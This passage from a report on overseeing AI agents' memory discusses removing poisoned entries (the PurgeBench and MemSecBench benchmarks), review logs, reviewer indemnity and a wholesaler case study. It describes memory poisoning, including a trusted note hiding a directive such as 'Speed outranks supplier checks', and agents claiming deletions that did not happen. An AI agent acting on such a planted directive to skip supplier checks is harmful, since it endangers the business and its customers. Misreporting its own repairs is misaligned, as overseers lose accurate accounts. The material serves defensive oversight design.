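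Removing everything that came from the entry is harder. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that traces of a deleted entry can remain where the agent can still retrieve them. In *Deployment-Time Memorization*, when researchers deleted only the original stored information, it could still be recovered from summaries in about 20% of instances. Nothing was recoverable when they also rewrote, dropped or blanked out the summaries.

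Munirathinam tested clean-up procedures that have to find the harmful entries themselves. His benchmark, PurgeBench, plants 30 of them in a memory store, runs a procedure and calculates a completeness score:

completeness = harmonic mean of (harmful entries removed, useful entries kept) × resistance to re-emergence

The harmonic mean is an average that falls to zero if either number is zero, so a procedure scores zero if it does nothing or if it wipes the whole store.

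The best of seven procedures deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. Software that scans for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because it looks for signs of hacking and leaked secrets, while the planted entries were plausible falsehoods. This was a small test on one storage system. Munirathinam designed both the benchmark and the format whose source field the best procedure used, so an independent test would be useful.

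One of the five kinds of harmful entry in PurgeBench is a legitimate note from a trusted source with a directive hidden in it. The non-destructive automatic methods removed none of these directives, because deleting the note would also have destroyed the true fact in it. "Late deliveries cause complaints, so favour speed" has the same form, and it came from the wholesaler's own agent. memorywire's recovery tool sets such notes aside for a person to judge. The wholesaler's reviewer would have to judge the note again, this time with five months of orders to look at.

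An outsider who wants to test the undo function should inspect the memory store. *MemSecBench* (2026) compares the store before and after a repair instead of relying on the agent's claim to have deleted something. It also counts a repair as failed if a harmless memory that is still needed gets lost. Checking the store is sensible because one of the storage systems Munirathinam connected doesn't reveal the identifiers that deletion requires, so a request to delete a single entry does nothing.

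For undo to work, the software has to record which entries went into each merge and keep the old versions. That takes storage and can conflict with people's right to have their personal data erased. Undo can also prevent only future harm, so it couldn't have recovered the bottling company's lost production.

### Logs, indemnity and a named executive

Logging can address blame directly. AWS recommends recording the reviewer's identity, when she received and answered each request, what she decided, and whether anyone escalated it. A lawyer could use such a log to find out who the reviewer was and how quickly she answered. The log should also record how many entries were waiting, what evidence was on her screen, and how consolidation later changed the text she reviewed.

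Deployers also have to keep logs long enough. *Article 26* requires them to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The hospital's supplier failed eight months after the clerk approved the note about suppliers, so a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period might have lost the evidence that could clear her. Detailed logs also let managers watch reviewers minute by minute, so the company should promise in writing what it will use them for.

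An indemnity here is the deployer's promise to cover damages and legal costs that result from a reviewer's good-faith approvals. An employee may already have much of this protection, so a promise of no discipline is probably worth more to her. For a freelancer who could owe $200,000, an indemnity makes a great difference. It also removes the deployer's financial reason to use freelancers to shield itself from liability. It is fair for the deployer to bear the cost if it set the workload. But the promise is worthless if the deployer goes bankrupt, and it can't keep the reviewer's name out of the news.

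"Good faith" needs a definition that a reviewer can meet. It should require her to open the entry, follow the written policy, and tell her manager if the workload makes that impossible.

A named executive should be responsible for the approval policy. At the wholesaler, the operations director would sign a statement of how many entries a reviewer handles, which processes bypass the gate and the latest catch rate. The log would show his name next to the reviewer's. Gaube and colleagues argue that effective oversight often needs people who monitor results over weeks and redesign the system, as well as people who correct single outputs. The director has the power to redesign the system, which a reviewer rarely has.

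Naming a responsible executive takes almost no effort, so it could easily become a formality. The executive needs the power to switch off memory consolidation, and someone more senior should check that he reads the figures he signs.

### Does protection make reviewers careless?

A manager might reasonably worry that a reviewer with an indemnity has little reason to read the 250th entry of the day. Bad faith is hard to prove, and some reviewers would take advantage of the indemnity.

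Blame after an accident is a poor way to make people careful. It comes months later, if anyone traces the harm at all, and it can fall on a careful reviewer as easily as a careless one. It also encourages a frightened reviewer to reject anything unfamiliar, since people rarely trace harm to a rejected note.

Planted entries reveal carelessness within days, even when nothing has gone wrong. A reviewer who keeps missing obvious ones while reviewing 40 entries a day should get a warning and eventually lose her protection. If she is reviewing 300 a day, the director should first reduce her workload.

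Testing with planted notes works less well for someone who reviews only a few entries a week, because she would see too few of them for a fair measurement. Her manager would have to go through some of her decisions with her instead. An employer with two review teams could also offer the indemnity to one team first and compare their catch rates to see whether the protection makes a difference.

### Applying the tests to the wholesaler

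Suppose the wholesaler's reviewer handled 300 entries a day in March and could reject any of them on her own.

| Test | Result | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Fail. She has 96 seconds for each entry. | Sort entries by risk, so that she sees about 30 a day. |
| Evidence | Fail. She sees changes to the memory store but not the purchasing manual. | Include the manual in a conflict check. |
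| Competence | Partial pass. She knows operations, but nobody has explained consolidation to her. | Show her how consolidation has changed past entries. |
| Authority | Pass for new entries, fail for rewritten ones. | Send rewritten entries back through the gate. |
| Personal cost | Unknown. An outsider would have to ask her and her colleagues. | Stop counting rejections against her, and protect good-faith decisions. |
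| Effect | Fail. Session records can revive an idea she has rejected. | Have the director review rejections each month and correct the agent's instructions. |

If the wholesaler could make only one of these changes, it should choose re-review after consolidation, because the July wording was the first with an obvious fault, though the reviewer would still have to notice it. The wholesaler could also add a safeguard outside the agent's memory by setting its purchasing software to refuse any order for food equipment until an employee has recorded a supplier check. The agent then couldn't buy the seals without a recorded check, even if it read "Speed outranks supplier checks" every morning.
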